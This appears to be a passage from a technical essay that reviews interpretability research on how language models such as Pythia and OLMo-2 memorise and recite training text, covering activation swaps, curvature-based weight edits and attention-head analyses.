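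Training hundreds of models is impractical at full scale. *TRAP* (2026) points out that a single pair of models gives an unbiased estimate, but Zhang and colleagues found single runs too noisy to use. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) needs only one model. It divides the probability of a continuation after its own opening by its average probability after thousands of random openings. A low ratio means the continuation is common regardless of its opening. On 50 passages, the logarithm of this ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation.

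By this test, 55 to 90 per cent of the passages that would have counted as memorised in the largest OPT and Llama models had common continuations. However, a four-token name counted as memorised if the model gave it a probability of as little as 1 per cent, a far weaker standard than reciting it. The test would also label some guesses as memorised, such as the next rows of a numbered table, because their ratio is high: they are improbable after a random opening and almost certain after the table's own opening.

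### Two models from one checkpoint

Huang and colleagues used the same comparison to look inside a model. They continued training a Pythia model in two separate runs, both starting from the same saved copy. The *control* run used ordinary training data. The *treatment* run used the same data in the same order, except that a new passage replaced an ordinary example at regular intervals, such as once in every 10,000 examples. The new passages came from texts published after the original training data was collected, and shared fewer than 50 characters in a row with that data. They made up less than 0.04 per cent of the treatment's data.

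The two models start from the same weights, so their activations remain largely compatible, and researchers can move an activation from one model to the other. Swapping activations between separately trained models would often fail simply because the models used different directions for the same features.

Copies of the model saved later in the original training learned to recite longer stretches of the new passages, and usually longer stretches of natural text than of shuffled text. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that recitation draws on general language ability. The result does show that a better model needs to store less to recite a passage, but it is only weak evidence about where the model stores that information. Suppose a model stores 100 bits about each passage in a completely separate place. If it needs 2.5 bits per token for natural text and 10 for shuffled text, it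 can recite 40 tokens of natural text but only 10 of shuffled text.

### Exchanging activations between the models

The experiment with the 160-million-parameter Pythia model used about 2,000 tokens from 120 recited passages. Huang and colleagues set aside the tokens that the control model already predicted correctly, which were about a quarter of the total. For the rest, they ran both models on the opening of a passage, copied activations from the treatment model into the control, and checked whether the control now produced the next token of the passage.

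To test an MLP layer, they compared three swaps:

1. They copied the activations around the layer but left the control's MLP with its own input.
2. They also copied the input to the MLP, so that the control's weights processed the treatment's activations.
3. They also copied the MLP's output, which includes whatever the treatment's weights contribute.

The *reuse ratio*, as one might call it, is

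(success of swap 2 − success of swap 1) / (success of swap 3 − success of swap 1)

Suppose the swaps produce the right token in 10, 40 and 60 per cent of cases. The treatment's MLP adds 50 points, and the control's MLP adds 30 when given the same input, so the ratio is 0.6. A ratio near 1 would mean that the layer didn't need to store anything about the passage, because everything specific to the passage was already in its input. A ratio near 0 would mean that the contribution depends on weights that changed during the extra training.

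The ratio was above 0.5 for most attention and MLP layers, so weights that never learned the passage could supply much of the computation needed to recite its next token. It was only about 0.3 for the MLP in layers 1 and 3 and for attention in layers 1 and 4, where Huang and colleagues suspect the model stores information about the passages.

The ratios are high partly because the two models had almost identical training and most of their weights will have changed little. A separate module for recited text would still have produced a different result, with ratios near 0 in a few layers and near 1 elsewhere. A low ratio doesn't show that a layer is used for only one passage, because each treatment model learned between four and ten passages, and some of the changes may be used for all of them.

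Copying the last layer's activations made the control produce the next token in 85 per cent of cases. This mainly confirms that the models are compatible, because the last layer's activations nearly determine the output. The control's failure to continue for long after any swap is more informative. Some swaps made it produce the next one or two tokens, but the success rate for four was close to zero. If any good language model could complete the recitation once the opening had set it off, the control should have gone further. However, each swap involved a single layer, so copying several layers at once might have made the control recite more of the passage.

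In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced one activation in the passage's opening with one from a random text, within the treatment model, and checked whether a later token changed. Many did not. A closing bracket, for example, depended on the opening bracket. They conclude that the model memorises some tokens and fills in the others from general knowledge of the language. But they replaced only one activation at a time, so a backup copy elsewhere in the passage's opening could have hidden a dependence, as may have happened with first letters in GPT-J.

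They also repeated the training with the attention weights frozen, so that only the MLP layers could change. When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model still learned to recite about 40 tokens, roughly 80 per cent as many as with all weights free. When it appeared once in every 50,000, the model couldn't recite it. Attention patterns from ordinary training evidently suffice for most of the recitation if the passage is frequent.

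### Separating weights by the curvature of the loss

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the weights behind recitation without choosing a passage first. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised text, some directions are very sharp, because a small change spoils the recitation. Averaged over many texts, these directions are flatter than those that affect every text moderately. For example, over a million texts, a direction with a curvature of 1,000 for one text and 0 for the others averages 0.001, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text averages 1.

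Calculating the full curvature is impossible for a large model, so Merullo and colleagues approximate it with *K-FAC*. For each weight matrix, they collect two averages over about 20 million tokens. One shows which directions are strong in the matrix's input, like C in the formula for ROME. The other shows which directions in its output most affect the loss. Each pair of an input direction v and an output direction u gives one component of the matrix, uvᵀ. The curvature of that component is approximately the strength of v multiplied by the strength of u's effect on the loss.

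Suppose the output directions have strengths 4 and 1, and the input directions 3 and 1. Multiplying each pair gives four components with curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, a total of 20. Merullo and colleagues keep the components with the highest curvature until they reach a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest. At 60 per cent, only the first component would remain. They applied this threshold to two of the MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model.

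The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained after the edit:

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78 per cent for companies' chief executives but hardly changed for countries' largest cities. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, where a perplexity of N means that predicting the next token is as hard as choosing among N equally likely tokens.

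The edit also stopped the model from reciting most passages that had not been used to choose the layers or the threshold. Exact recitation of famous quotations fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. The deleted components must therefore support recitation in general. This is good evidence that recitation depends on rarely used directions more than reasoning does, but weaker evidence for item-specific storage, because a rarely used direction can still be shared by many items. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is shared across many sums, but it is inactive on most text, so its average curvature could be low.

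Small error rates per token can also make exact recitation fail. If a model gets each token right 93 per cent of the time, independently, it will complete a 48-token passage only about 3 per cent of the time. Slight damage to the model could therefore look like the loss of a separate store for recited text. This can't explain the whole result, because the quotations required only eight tokens. On the same assumption, a success rate of 16 per cent would mean about 80 per cent accuracy per token, which is more than slight damage. The result also doesn't depend entirely on curvature. A simpler edit, which removed the smallest components of the matrices in layer 21 without using curvature data, reduced recitation of the quotations to 17.5 per cent at a similar perplexity.

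Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the low-curvature components may contain precise general mechanisms instead of narrow ones, and that the memorised text would probably resurface after more training. The separation was also partial. Before any editing, the flatter half of the input directions at layer 22 was about 23 per cent more active on memorised text than on other text.

### Classes of memorised text

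If some recited text is recalled and some is guessed, a model may process the two differently. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) tested this using Pythia's attention weights, which show how much each token draws on each earlier one. They trained small image-recognition networks to sort the patterns of weights into classes, and compared 54 ways of defining the classes.

The best scheme had three classes. *Non-memorised* text fails the 32-token test. *Guessed* text passes, but its opening largely determines the continuation, as in templates and repetitions. *Recalled* text is everything else that passes. The networks' F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was at least 89 per cent for every class. Under an earlier scheme, from 2024, which separated recalled texts with many copies in the training data from those with few, the score for the worst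 class was 65 per cent. Dentan and colleagues conclude that frequent repetition makes memorisation more likely but does not change the mechanism.

Guessed text was identifiable from patterns in the lower layers, where tokens attended to earlier repetitions, and recalled text from patterns in the last layers, where each token drew mainly on the few tokens before it.

This doesn't yet show two mechanisms. The definition of guessed text depends partly on the overlap between opening and continuation, and repeated words produce visible diagonal lines in the attention weights whether or not the model has memorised them, so the networks may have detected the repetition. Memorised and ordinary texts also differ in type. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) found that about three quarters of the memorised passages in three Pythia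 models were code or other text with strict rules. A fairer comparison would match the two classes by type of text.

### The same attention heads for different passages

Chen and colleagues compared 20 models from six families with public training data. Within a family, larger models recited a larger share of their training text. The share also differed up to a hundredfold between families, and was highest in a family trained only on code. In Pythia and StarCoder, half of the 32-token opening was often enough to produce the same recitation.

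The researchers removed *attention heads*, the separate units of an attention layer, one at a time and observed how the recitation changed. They then compared the most important 20 per cent of heads for different passages using intersection over union, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Sets chosen at random would overlap by about 11 per cent. For two passages of the same type, such as code, the average overlap was 58 to 97 per cent, depending on the model. The overlap between types was much lower, at 14 to 52 per cent, and under 5 per cent of heads were important for every type.

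So passages don't have attention heads of their own, and the heads used to recite them may not be specific to recitation. Chen and colleagues ranked heads only on memorised text, and a head that matters for reciting code may matter for writing any code. Their printed formula also gives a higher score to heads whose removal changes *fewer* tokens, the opposite of what they describe. This is probably a misprint, but if they used the formula as printed, the heads they ranked highest are the least important ones.

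Chen and colleagues also added noise to the first layer's activations. Later layers partly corrected the disturbance, but less well for memorised text. They take this as a sign that some components are specific to memorisation. The same result would occur if recitation depended on a delicate trigger in the text's opening.

### A separate store or a small trigger

One view is that a model keeps recited text in a separate store and uses its general language ability only to read it out. Huang and colleagues favour the other view, that the opening of a passage produces a set of abstract features that trigger the recitation, and the model generates much of the passage as it would any other text.

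The trigger view explains why the wording of the opening can vary. Pythia 6.9B still recited the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* when the Dursleys' address was changed to number ten, but not when their name was changed to Kingsley. The view also explains why methods for removing recited text often fail. After two such methods, a small model could still recite 22 per cent of the targeted passages in full from the original opening, and 56 per cent from slightly altered ones. Part of that increase arises because the higher figure uses the best result from about a thousand altered openings, some of which included more of the passage.

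But a trigger can't replace the missing information. If models that never saw a passage need 150 bits to encode it, a model that recites it has to get nearly all of those bits from its weights. The control failed after one or two tokens, which suggests that it needed this information again as the passage went on. The store view explains this failure and the large drop in recitation after Merullo and colleagues' edit. It fits less well with the edit's damage to arithmetic and facts, and with how much of the computation the control's own weights could do.

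The results best fit many small changes, mostly in the MLP layers, that correct the model's ordinary predictions where they would differ from the passage. A model that already predicts "very much" after "thank you" needs no correction there. Frequent phrases such as "pick up" may be stored the same way, as a small addition to a strong shared representation of "up".

It is still unclear whether these changes are specific to individual passages, because the control had learned no new passages. One could train a third copy from the same checkpoint on a different set of passages and use it in place of the control. If its MLP layers supported recitation of the first set no better than the control's did, the changes would be specific to the passages learned. If they did clearly better, some of the changes would help with recitation in general.
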